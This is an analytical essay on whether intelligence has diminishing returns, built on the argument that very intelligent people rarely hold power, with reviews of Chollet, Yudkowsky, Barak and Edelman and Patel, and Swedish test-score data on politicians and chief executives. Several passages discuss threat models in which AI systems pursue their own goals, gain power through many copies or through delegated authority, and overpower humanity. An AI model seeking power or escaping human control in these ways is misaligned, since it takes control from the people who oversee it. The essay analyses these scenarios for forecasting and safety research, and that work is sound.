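# Whether intelligence has diminishing returns in human life, and what the scarcity of very intelligent people in power shows

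## The argument from who holds power

Psychologists have measured intelligence for more than a century, and the scores loosely predict how well people do at school and at work. It is less clear whether the advantage keeps growing at the very top of the range. That question now matters to people who forecast artificial intelligence. Some expect a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and want to know how much power it could gain by being clever.

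One argument for diminishing returns is based on who holds power today. Chief executives, mayors and members of parliament are mostly brighter than average, but few of them are among the brightest people in their countries. If much more intelligence brought much more power, the argument goes, theoretical physicists would be in charge, and they are not. On this view, each gain in intelligence must be worth less than the one before, so a machine with an enormous amount of it would be less formidable than many people fear.

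Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. If higher intelligence gave a large advantage at every level, people from the extreme top of the distribution would hold most powerful positions, meaning posts that direct many people or large resources.
2. They do not hold most of them.
3. So the returns to intelligence diminish within the human range, the span found among living people: each further equal step adds less than the step before.
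4. The returns keep diminishing beyond the human range.
5. So a superintelligence would not gain overwhelming power through intelligence alone.

Test scores could settle only step 2. Step 1 assumes that able people want powerful jobs and that little besides ability decides who gets them. Even if steps 1 and 2 are both true, step 3 does not quite follow. They rule out a large advantage at every level, but a small, constant advantage would fit the facts as well as a shrinking one. Step 4 extrapolates from people to minds unlike any person's. Step 5 covers only power gained "through intelligence alone", so it does not rule out an AI that gains power some other way, for instance by running as a million copies or because people give it authority.

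### Test scores, the bell curve and correlation

An intelligence test is a set of short problems, such as continuing a number series, explaining a word, or picking the missing piece of a pattern. People who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the others, so a single total is informative. Test makers give the problems to a large sample of the population and score each person by how their total ranks against that sample. The score leaves out much of what minds do, such as noticing that a colleague is about to quit.

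Test makers scale IQ scores to follow a bell curve, with most people near the middle and fewer towards either end. The average is 100, and the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread, is 15 points.

| Score | IQ | Share of people above it |
|---|---|---|
| +1 SD | 115 | 15.9%, about 1 in 6 |
| +2 SD | 130 | 2.3%, about 1 in 44 |
| +3 SD | 145 | 0.13%, about 1 in 740 |

Each time the bar rises by one SD, it excludes a larger share of the people who remain. About one in seven people above +1 SD are also above +2 SD, and about one in seventeen people above +2 SD are also above +3 SD. A country with ten million adults has about 13,500 above +3 SD.

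Much of the evidence on leaders comes from the Swedish and Finnish militaries, which tested young men at enlistment and recorded the results in stanines, a scale of nine bands. Band 5 holds the middle 20% of people and band 9 the top 4%. Each band is half an SD wide, except the two at the ends, which include everyone further out. Subtracting 5 from a group's average stanine and halving the result gives its distance from the population mean in SDs, so a group averaging 7 is about one SD above the mean. Band 9 begins at +1.75 SD, an IQ of about 126, so a man at +2 SD and a man at +4 SD both score 9.

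Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no linear relation and +1 means a perfect positive one. When both quantities follow bell curves, people who are *z* SDs above average on one will, on average, be *r* × *z* SDs above average on the other, where *r* is the correlation. Suppose test scores and income correlated at 0.3. People at +3 SD on the test would then average 0.3 × 3 = +0.9 SD in income, though their incomes would vary nearly as much as those of the whole population. Likewise, people at +3 SD in income would average +0.9 SD on the test. Because a correlation summarizes the whole range in one number, it cannot show whether the relation flattens near the top.

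### From forum threads to Chollet

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing shaped much of the debate about AI risk, described the contrast behind step 2 as a stock image of a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire chief executive with an IQ of merely 120. He thought it was misleading because the social skill and enthusiasm that help the executive succeed also come from the brain, and because the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on a scale that runs from amoeba to human. A commenter quotes the passage beneath *Against intelligence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that goes well beyond step 2 by claiming that power is "very unrelated to intelligence".

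In a 2008 essay, *Competent Elites*, Yudkowsky disputed step 2 itself. He had grown up thinking that executives were charming people who rose through flattery. Then he went to a gathering where around half the guests were chief executives of something, and found them "visibly much smarter than average mortals". He admitted that the sample was cherry-picked, since the organisers were the kind of people who would invite him, and said that the few members of Congress he had met impressed him less. Commenters added that seeming smart is a large part of a chief executive's job. Impressions like these are some evidence that leaders are smarter than average, but we can't use them to distinguish +1 SD from +3 SD, and step 2 depends on that difference.

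By the mid-2010s, LessWrong commenters were arguing the opposite with rough numbers. Past an IQ of 130 or 140, they said, extra points seemed to make little difference, or else geniuses would control vast resources. A question posted on the forum, *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, follows steps 1 to 3 almost in order. The questioner argues that if intelligence reliably brought power, most powerful people would be highly intelligent, yet many politicians and celebrities make obviously poor decisions. The questioner also suspects survivorship bias in the usual counterexamples, because for every Elon Musk there may be millions of equally bright people nobody has heard of. For step 4, the questioner guesses that on most important decisions a vastly more intelligent AI might pick an option with a 48% chance of success where a person picks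 one with 45%. A three-point edge is not obviously small, though, since casinos get rich by repeating bets that, in some games, give them a smaller one.

François Chollet, the engineer who created the neural-network library Keras, gave the argument its best-known form in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Chollet reasoned that if the brain alone determined how well people solve problems, the rare people with IQs far above the normal range would solve problems thought unsolvable and "would take over the world". They do neither, so he concluded that exceptional intelligence does not by itself bring proportionally exceptional power.

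His explanation was that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A clever human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and the bottleneck today is the environment, not the brain. An AI with a superhuman brain, put in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart contemporary person. If it could, he added, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be doing so. With that sentence he moves from step 3 to steps 4 and 5. He thought better AI would come from civilisation as a whole, never from a single mind improving itself.

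Yudkowsky answered passage by passage that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. On step 2 he mostly repeated the reply of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had named von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. He argued mainly against step 4, on the grounds that people differ very little from one another. If a new mental ability needed ten separate parts, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the parts. Einstein therefore cannot have had much mental machinery that other people lack, and had the common machinery in a slightly different size. A pattern found within so narrow a range doesn't limit what is possible outside it, just as the failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build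 rockets would have been a poor reason to predict that no human could walk on the Moon.

The reply also uses the board game Go as evidence. No human could learn Go alone, without centuries of accumulated play, and then beat the world's best players. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, did it in three days of playing against itself. The general rule that variation among humans shows the limits of cognitive power is therefore false, and anyone who thinks it holds for a particular skill needs to explain why. Yudkowsky answered Chollet's faith in civilisation over individuals with a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who were coordinating their moves on an internet forum.

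The Go example weakens Chollet's inference more than his conclusion. Human limits do not bound machines at Go, but they may still roughly bound them in politics or business. A program can play Go millions of times from the same starting position, whereas nobody can rerun an election to see what a different speech would have done.

### The top 0.1% and later versions

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, also responded to Chollet that month. In *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) he agreed that the individuals who changed history typically had advantages besides intelligence, and mentioned William James Sidis, a famous prodigy who achieved little as an adult. But he disagreed with Chollet's view that scientific progress is linear. He thought it was accelerating, and that even a simulated population of average humans would speed up discovery if it were large and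 fast enough.

Five years later, Barak and Ben Edelman quantified step 1 in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They grant that there is more to intelligence than IQ, but expect AI's main advantage over people to be processing large amounts of information quickly, and they take IQ as the nearest human measure of that skill. If that skill were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scores, roughly 3 SD or more above the population mean. A group of such people would average 9, the top of the stanine scale. The Swedish leaders whose scores they cite average less than 1 SD above the population mean.

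Companies might do better under cleverer chief executives but fail to choose them. Barak and Edelman find this implausible, arguing in a footnote that chief executives are paid so much that firms would be unlikely to keep passing over better candidates. But high pay pushes firms towards the best candidates only if boards can recognise them, and Barak and Edelman write elsewhere in the essay that judging even human chief executives is controversial, and that success and failure can be hard to tell apart in hindsight.

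They accept all five steps, with qualifications. For step 4 they rely less on leaders' scores than on how unpredictable the world is over long horizons. For step 5 they compare an AI that has long-term goals with people who have capable AI tools of their own. They picture two rival firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They think the second firm would have a slight advantage at most. They do not say that an AI capable of long-term planning is impossible.

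Other writers use step 2 without much of the rest of the argument. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful. Thought Shrapnel's *AI, domination, and moral character* reproduces the remark. This is a point about motive and does not support step 3, because if physicists do not care to govern, their absence from government does not show how well they would do it. LeCun concludes that people will stay in charge of AI because they will design it that way. Entrepreneur quotes him as saying of future systems that "we're going to be their boss".

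The blogger Curtis Yarvin does not use steps 1 and 2. In Gray Mirror's *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, he argues that the smartest living people are already near the top of the curve, because no amount of thinking replaces missing information and a machine that acts through people can only tell them things they would heed. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, another forum essay, accepts that the most politically powerful people are not the smartest, and explains this by what it calls keyholder power. For example, a bank moves a billionaire's money in response to his signature, regardless of how intelligent he is. The essay rejects step 5, suggesting that a large enough lead in intelligence would probably allow sudden jumps in power, but doubts that any individual in history has made such a jump.

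The most recent prominent version is by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who writes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that "the physicists are not running the world." He guesses that extreme power may correlate less with abstract reasoning than with height. So he holds step 2 firmly. He does not need steps 3 and 4, because he thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. He accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives a successful politician has, but he does not think that training a system to be very good at coding and similar work pushes it strongly in that direction.

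Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, without any single AI outthinking the world. He supports this by distinguishing individuals from societies. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. One reader replied that an AI could be a whole society, made up of thousands of near-identical copies with a physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people. If that is right, Patel's example counts against step 5, because the kind of power that Trevithick's talent gave Britain would go to the copies.

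### Why forecasters care

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, and whether one could happen depends on returns. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calls the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. If each round of improvement makes the next one smaller, the process may eventually stop. If the rounds stay the same size or grow, it continues until something else stops it. Evidence about leaders bears on this question only indirectly, because a system could be a mediocre politician and a superb designer of AI, and returns might diminish steeply in one occupation and hardly at all in the other.

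The argument bears more directly on what researchers call loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and overpower humanity. A forecaster who accepts step 5 will think this much less likely. Yarvin goes furthest, advising people who study AI risk to take their grant money to the beach. Barak and Edelman would change the focus of safety research. Much of it tries to give AI systems the right goals, because researchers expect that nobody could stop a powerful system with the wrong ones. Barak and Edelman argue that if superior intelligence does not bring overwhelming power, the methods societies use against human wrongdoers may still work. They would put more effort into securing computer systems against attack and into building AI that is just as useful but has only short-term goals.

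## What "twice as smart" and "diminishing returns" mean

Step 3 says that the returns to intelligence diminish. Writers in this debate use "intelligence" for at least three different things, and "returns" is unclear until someone specifies what the return is and how to measure it. Depending on how these terms are defined, step 3 can be true by arithmetic or false by definition.

### Three meanings of intelligence

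Psychologists usually use "intelligence" to mean whatever intelligence tests measure. The argument based on who holds power relies on this meaning, because test scores are the only measure of intelligence available for large numbers of leaders.

AI researchers tend to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* discusses 71 definitions of intelligence collected by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky preferred the AI researchers' definitions, such as the one Legg wrote with Marcus Hutter: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". He thought IQ was too parochial, and compared it to a "Fly-Q test" standardised on the average pigeon, which he wrote would not have helped the Wright brothers much.

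In its broadest sense, intelligence is whatever separates human minds from those of mice. Yudkowsky uses this meaning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares. On the book's website, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* points out that over thirty years humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. The difference between humans and chimpanzees that explains this record is much bigger than the difference between two chemists.

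The argument from who holds power cannot define intelligence as power, because step 2, which says that the most intelligent people do not hold most of the powerful positions, would then be false by definition. When someone asked Patel what intelligence was, he said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that on his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

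Patel's alternative was to define intelligence as skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes, which is close to what tests measure. Under this definition, step 2 could be true, and data could show whether it is. But any diminishing returns would then apply only to that kind of ability, and an AI could gain power through a different kind.

Patel may have given up the goal-based definition too easily. Legg and Hutter's definition requires success in a *wide range* of environments. Stalin succeeded in one, which doesn't show how he would have done in others. The definition also leaves the goals open, so a monk who wants silence and gets it has succeeded too. A ruler's achievements are also partly the work of the millions of people who carry out his orders.

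The same problem came up in 2008, when Yudkowsky tried to measure goal achievement in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He took the probability that an outcome picked at random from all the possible ones would be at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one the agent got. He then converted it to bits with a base-2 logarithm, so that a one-in-a-million result counts as about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion result as about 40. The first commenter asked what distinguished this from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, Yudkowsky answered by dividing the optimization power by the resources used. A dictator who needs a secret police to achieve his goals might then rank below a village mayor who uses only a telephone.

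The economist Robin Hanson replied that dividing by resources made little sense. He suggested a production function, which gives the output on some task as a function of everything that goes into it:

*output* = *f*(*intelligence*, *money*, *staff*, *time*, …)

The return to intelligence is then the partial derivative of *f* with respect to intelligence, meaning the extra output from a little more intelligence when the other inputs stay the same. Returns diminish if that derivative falls as intelligence rises. This states step 3 more clearly than anything in the popular debate. It also shows why comparing presidents with physicists is weak evidence, since the two groups differ in many inputs besides intelligence.

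Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could supply the numbers this definition requires. An essay or a plan does not come in countable units, and using market prices only leaves the valuation to other people. He admitted that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of minds can't be ranked. So Patel's objection doesn't refute the goal-based definition, but nobody has used that definition to score presidents.

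### Charisma and the brain

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the dilemma by using the broadest meaning. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, another page on the book's website, they accept that nerds don't run the world and that many of the most successful people are charismatic politicians, chief executives or pop stars. They reply, as Yudkowsky did about the billionaire chief executive, that charm also comes from the brain. They write that charisma "isn't a substance produced by your kidneys", even if much of it is unconscious. By artificial intelligence they mean the full range of mental abilities, including those that let an orator move a crowd to tears.

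This is a good answer to anyone who pictures a superintelligence as a far more capable physicist. If charm and political judgement count as intelligence, the physicist is not clearly more intelligent than the politician, so the physicist's lack of power is no longer puzzling.

However, this meaning makes "intelligence brings power" nearly true by definition, much as it was for Patel, because nearly everything people do to gain power involves their brains. Only things like luck, looks and inherited money fall outside it. The definition also can't settle whether an AI that is superb at mathematics would be equally good at winning people over, because that depends on how its developers train it.

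*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends a goal-based definition of intelligence and argues that general intelligence can't be reduced to a single linear quantity, except arbitrarily. An AI may therefore be superhuman in one domain and worse than most people in another, and may make surprising errors even where it is usually brilliant. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject a single quantity in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, and add that gains in intelligence may not always translate directly into gains in power. They still think an AI could surpass humans as much as humans surpass chimpanzees, a gap that also exists without a single number to measure it.

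### Why an IQ of 200 is not twice an IQ of 100

"Twice as smart" is ill-defined. One reader of Patel's essay, who imagined an AI "1000x more intellectually capable" than humanity, admitted that those terms had the same problem.

"Twice as smart" once had a rough meaning for children. Early testers worked out a child's mental age, divided it by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a five-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old had an IQ of 200. The method makes no sense for adults, since the average sixty-year-old does not reason twice as well as the average thirty-year-old. The test publisher RIOT IQ says in *What Does an IQ of 200 Mean?* that every famous score above 200 comes from that era or from unverified legend.

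Modern IQ scores are ranks fitted to a bell curve, so they show how rare a person's performance is but don't measure how much thinking that person can do. If the best scorer in a sample of a thousand learned to solve problems ten times as hard, she would still rank first out of a thousand, so her IQ would not change. An IQ of 200 is 6.67 SD above the mean, which RIOT IQ puts at about one person in 76 billion, so we would expect no one alive to reach it.

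The psychologist Richard Haier also points out in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* (2014) that a person with an IQ of 130 is not 30% smarter than a person with an IQ of 100. That comparison would require a ratio scale, which has a true zero, like the scales for length and weight. Haier says that no such scale exists yet for intelligence.

Unlike "twice as smart," "diminishing returns" requires only an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal amounts. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* (Student and Read, 2025) gives the Celsius scale as an example. Twenty degrees is not twice as hot as ten, but the step from 10 to 20 is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is only ordinal. It ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which, and the gap between 9 and 10 need not match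 the gap between 1 and 2.

Specialists disagree about which of these IQ resembles. RIOT IQ's *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025) treats IQ as an interval scale, on which the difference between 80 and 90 equals the difference between 110 and 120. Haier also calls the scale interval, but he says that three points gained at 100 are not equivalent to three points gained at 133, which seems inconsistent with an interval scale. Beaujean, Benson and colleagues say in *A Misuse of IQ Scores* (2018) that the scores are ordinal at best. They argue that a unit such as the kelvin is a fixed amount of what it measures, whereas an SD only describes how spread out a group's scores are.

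Beaujean and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, because test makers choose to fit scores to a bell curve. They could do the same with incomes. The step from +2 to +3 SD would then cover far more money than the step from the mean to +1 SD, but the fitted scores wouldn't show it. As with income, each SD of intelligence might cover a bigger difference near the top, or it might cover a smaller one. If it covers a smaller one, each further SD could bring a smaller reward simply because it adds less ability.

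Chess ratings show what a scale with meaningful intervals looks like. FIDE, the international chess federation, calls its rating scale "an arbitrary one" in its 2023 rating regulations, and a player rated 2000 is not twice as good as one rated 1000. But the gap between two players predicts a result. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* give the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, as

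*expected score* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where *D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. With a lead of 200 points the stronger player should score 76%, the figure that ChessBase also gives in *The Elo rating system*. The formula gives the same 76% for 1200 against 1000 as for 2700 against 2500.

Psychologists can build tests along similar lines. In the Rasch model, each question plays the part of a chess opponent, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

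ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *ability* − *difficulty*

Here *P* is the probability of answering correctly. A fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed amount, whatever the person's starting ability. But the equation gives equal intervals only if people's answers follow it. Student and Read illustrate a failure with an invented 20-question test, in which 72% of people with 9 right answers overall get a certain question right, but only 69% of people with 14 do. If a single ability explained the answers, the stronger group should do better on every question, so this result is evidence against the scale unless it is due to chance. In their simulations, the method they tested detected such failures poorly with 250 test-takers and fairly consistently with 1,000. They write that researchers routinely assume equal intervals and rarely check.

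Forecasting has a usable scale too. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into prediction and steering. They score a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so raising that probability from 10% to 20% improves the score as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. Steering has no equally neutral score, because a judge first has to know what outcome the agent wanted.

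### Diminishing in which units?

Even if the intervals on the ability scale are equal, whether returns diminish depends on how we measure the outcome. A chess player's expected score is 50% against an equal, 76% with a 200-point rating lead, 91% with a 400-point lead and 97% with a 600-point lead. The gains shrink from 26 to 15 to 6 percentage points, but each step multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by about 3.2, so returns are constant by that measure. The choice of measure matters in the same way for Yudkowsky's bits. A one-in-a-trillion outcome is a million times rarer than a one-in-a-million outcome, but it is only twice as many bits.

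Pay is the case that matters most in this debate. The table shows three invented patterns, all of which start at 50,000.

| Test score | Each SD adds 20% | Each SD adds 10,000 | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| +1 SD | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| +2 SD | 72,000 | 70,000 | 71,000 |
| +3 SD | 86,400 | 80,000 | 83,000 |

When each SD adds 20%, the raises are 10,000, then 12,000, then 14,400. The pattern is a straight line when plotted in percentage terms and curves upwards when plotted in money. When each SD adds 10,000, the line is straight in money, but the percentage raises fall from 20% to 17% to 14%. In the last column, the raises grow in money (10,000, 11,000, 12,000) but shrink as percentages (20%, 18%, 17%). One economist could correctly report increasing returns from those four salaries while another correctly reported diminishing returns.

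An employer deciding what a more able recruit is worth would naturally measure the gain in money. Percentages suit anything that compounds, such as a fund that reinvests its profits. Power has no agreed unit. If a general goes from commanding 1,000 soldiers to 10,000, we can describe the gain as 9,000 soldiers or as a tenfold increase, and people debating superintelligence rarely specify which kind of gain they mean.

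A plateau, unlike diminishing returns, doesn't depend on the choice of scale. If the median person at +3 SD earns no more than the median person at +2 SD, pay has levelled off between those two scores, whether it is measured in dollars, in percentages or on any other scale that keeps amounts of money in the same order. The test's intervals don't have to be equal either, because the comparison only requires one group to rank above the other. "The rewards stop" is therefore a much firmer claim than "the rewards diminish", and people often shift from saying that rewards diminish to saying that they stop.

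### Getting a post, doing it well, earning and discovering

The debate also mixes up at least four outcomes, and intelligence could have a different curve for each.

Leaders' test scores are evidence about who gets a post. Posts are scarce, since a country has one prime minister however clever its citizens are, so getting one depends on a candidate's advantage over rivals. The chance of getting one is also tiny, which raises the problem of units again. Suppose the chance of becoming a chief executive were 1 in 100,000 at one score, 1 in 10,000 at the next and 1 in 2,000 at the one after. The first step multiplies the chance by ten and the second only by five, but the second adds 40 chief executives per 100,000 people, compared with 9 for the first.

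Performing well in the post is a different outcome from getting it. If voters favour tall candidates with good voices, intelligence may barely affect who becomes mayor but greatly affect how well the city manages its budget. Evidence on performance has to compare mayors with other mayors, which excludes everyone who never became one.

Earnings are easier to measure, but they partly reflect what people choose to do. When a mathematician takes a university job over a better-paid one at a hedge fund, the return to mathematical ability appears lower, even though the mathematician is just as able.

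Discovery differs again because other people can use the result. Trevithick gained almost nothing in posts or pay from his steam engine, but Britain gained a great deal from it. Discoveries are also hard to count, because a tally of patents gives the same weight to a new steam engine and a new bottle opener.

To test step 3, researchers have to choose an ability scale, an outcome and a unit, and compare people who had similar opportunities and wanted the same thing. For leadership posts, one testable version uses test scores and relative chances. If people at +2 SD who want to run a company are three times as likely to do so as equally ambitious people at +1 SD, this version predicts that equally ambitious people at +3 SD are less than three times as likely to do so as those at +2 SD.

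## How leaders score on intelligence tests

Step 2 is the claim that people from the extreme top of the intelligence distribution do not hold most positions of power. Checking this requires leaders' actual scores, not impressions from meeting them. After Yudkowsky reported how bright the executives at his gathering had seemed, Robin Hanson commented on the blog Overcoming Bias that people at the top are good at giving other top people the impression that they are smart. He wanted some measure other than how "sparkly" they seemed.

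A written test taken at 18 comes closer to what Hanson asked for, because charm can't raise the score and hardly anyone that age has a career yet. For decades Sweden gave such a test to nearly every young man, and two research teams have matched the results to the jobs the men held later.

### Swedish politicians

In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) started with everyone who ran for a municipal council or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010, more than 200,000 people. They matched the candidates to enlistment records for men born from 1951 to 1980. About 90% of men born in those years went through enlistment, three-quarters of them at 18 and nearly all the rest at 19. The cognitive test covered problem solving, induction, and numerical, verbal, spatial and technical comprehension. Recruits had a reason to try because better results led to more rewarding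 placements.

Psychologists also interviewed the men who reached band 5, and gave each a leadership score from 1 to 9 for traits such as social maturity, perseverance and emotional stability. The psychologist had already seen the man's cognitive score, so the two scores, which correlate at 0.34, are not quite independent. Charm can also raise an interview score more easily than a written test score.

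The table shows the averages for 2011. The conversions to SDs use the paper's population mean of 5.1 and SD of 1.9.

| Group | Cognitive score | SDs above the mean | Equivalent IQ | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing council candidates | 5.5 | 0.21 | 103 | 5.5 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 0.42 | 106 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.58 | 109 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.68 | 110 | 6.6 |
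| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.37 | 106 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.58 | 109 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.84 | 113 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.89 | 113 | 6.5 |
| Political scientists at universities | 6.8 | 0.89 | 113 | 5.8 |
| Economists at universities | 7.0 | 1.00 | 115 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.21 | 118 | 6.5 |

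Barak and Edelman took their scores from the same table and converted them by subtracting 5 and dividing by 2. This part of their argument is sound, since none of the conversions is off by more than about 0.03 SD. The choice of year affects the scores slightly more. When Dal Bó and colleagues pool six elections from 1991 to 2010, mayors average 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7, or +0.68 and +0.84 SD. The pooled figures are probably steadier than those for 2011, which cover only 247 mayors, but they count a politician once for every term served. With either set of figures, the average member of parliament has an IQ of roughly 110 to 113.

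Scores rise at every step from losing candidate to councillor to mayor to member of parliament. The parties seem to do some of this sorting. They decide the order of names on the ballot, and the candidates they put first score higher on average than those in any of the next seven places. Councillors outscore the local population in 96% of municipalities, so the pattern doesn't come from just a few big cities.

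But scores don't follow power exactly. Swedish mayors lead municipalities that run schools, child care and elder care and employ a fifth of the country's workforce. Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, yet members of parliament score a little higher. Doctors and university economists score higher on intelligence than every group of politicians or chief executives in the table, but the economists score well below mayors and the heads of large companies on leadership.

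Dal Bó and colleagues found that politicians scored higher than their brothers on enlistment tests, so a privileged home doesn't fully explain their high scores. Such a home could give a child both a good education and useful connections, but if connections alone explained who became a politician, the brothers should score just as high. On the cognitive test, the gap between councillors and their brothers is about a third of an SD, or 70% of the gap between councillors and the population. On the leadership score, the corresponding figure is 78%.

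The councillors' fathers also had incomes spread almost evenly across the Swedish distribution. Councillors whose fathers were in the poorest quarter outscored others from that quarter by 0.50 SD, and the gap in the richest quarter was 0.39 SD. So something about the individual matters, but the comparison can't isolate intelligence, because the brighter brother may also have been more persistent.

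### Swedish chief executives

*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2017) uses the same military records for about 1.3 million men born from 1951 to 1978. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The study leaves out banks, insurers and firms with fewer than five employees. Its noncognitive score comes from a psychologist's interview and covers willingness to take responsibility, independence, an outgoing character, persistence, emotional stability and initiative. A strong wish to serve in the military did not raise the score, so the score should be relevant to civilian life too.

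| Company's total assets, in kronor | Men | Cognitive score | Noncognitive score | Height | Share in cognitive band 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 million | 21,937 | 6.02 | 6.14 | 180.3 cm | 6.6% |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3,266 | 6.60 | 6.67 | 181.4 cm | 10.6% |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 672 | 6.84 | 6.93 | 181.6 cm | 13.2% |
| Over 10 billion | 148 | 7.16 | 7.36 | 183.5 cm | 16.9% |
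| All men tested | 1,268,176 | 5.15 | 5.09 | 179.1 cm | 4.2% |

Ten billion kronor was about 1.3 billion dollars, so the 148 men in the top group ran the largest companies in the country. They averaged about +1.04 SD on the cognitive test, an IQ of 116. That is higher than the figure for large companies in the other study, which set the cutoff at 250 employees and so included many smaller firms. Doctors scored higher still, with an average of 7.49 and 28% in band 9.

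The median head of a large company ranks above 83% of men on cognitive ability, 92% on noncognitive ability and 74% on height. Yudkowsky had noticed that the men at his gathering were unusually tall, and suspected that something besides competence had helped them. Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted which men became chief executives. Noncognitive ability got 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. By those weights, a centimetre of height counts about as much as 0.9 IQ points. On the combined measure, the median large-company head ranks above 95% of men. His combined rank is higher than his rank on any one trait because few people are high on all three.

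Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top. "Necessary" fits the large companies well. Only one of the 148 men who ran them scored below band 5 on the cognitive test, and 95% scored higher than at least two-thirds of the population on the traits combined. It fits small companies badly, because about one in six of their chief executives scored below band 5. The traits are clearly not sufficient, since more than 60,000 men had a combination at least as good as the median large-company head's. About 18,000 of them worked in corporate management, including 3,610 who ran smaller companies.

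Barak and Edelman thought that firms would not keep overlooking cleverer candidates. The study's family firms allow a rough check, because founders do not need a board to pick them. If boards were turning away the brightest people, we might expect founders to outscore hired executives. Founders average 5.77 on the cognitive test, compared with 6.29 for the heads of non-family firms. They tend to run smaller companies in different industries, and the gap shrinks to about 0.1 SD once the researchers adjust for that. This evidence is weak, since starting a company selects for other things, such as a taste for risk, but it does not suggest that boards keep brilliant people out.

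Among the chief executives, the logarithm of pay rises in close to a straight line with each of the three traits. Each equal step up in a trait therefore goes with about the same percentage increase in pay, which is a growing amount in kronor. One more SD of cognitive ability goes with about 13% more pay when the other two traits stay the same. To check whether very high intelligence might be a handicap in the job, the researchers used the underlying subtest results to split cognitive band 9 into four slices, each holding about 1% of the population. The straight line fitted well everywhere except at the very lowest scores.

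That result covers only men who already ran companies, and individuals vary widely around the averages the line describes. The traits, together with adjustments for the year, account for about 9% of the variation in their pay. The heads of large companies earn about twelve times as much as the population, and Adams and colleagues attribute only about a tenth of that premium to the three traits. About one man in six outscores the median large-company head on the cognitive test, but only one in a thousand earns more.

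The study has a little evidence on how well chief executives perform in the job. The researchers followed about 1,700 who moved between companies, so they could partly separate the executive's effect from the company's. Companies run by men with higher cognitive scores tended to have slightly lower operating returns. Adams and colleagues suspect that struggling companies seek out better executives, which would produce this result even if clever executives improve returns. The traits explained almost none of the differences in management style.

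### What the Swedish scores leave out

The test can't distinguish between scores in its top band, band 9, which begins at +1.75 SD, but this has little effect on the averages. About 25 of the 148 large-company heads are in band 9, and the conversion counts them as about +2 SD. If they averaged +3 SD instead, the average for all 148 would rise only from +1.04 to about +1.2 SD.

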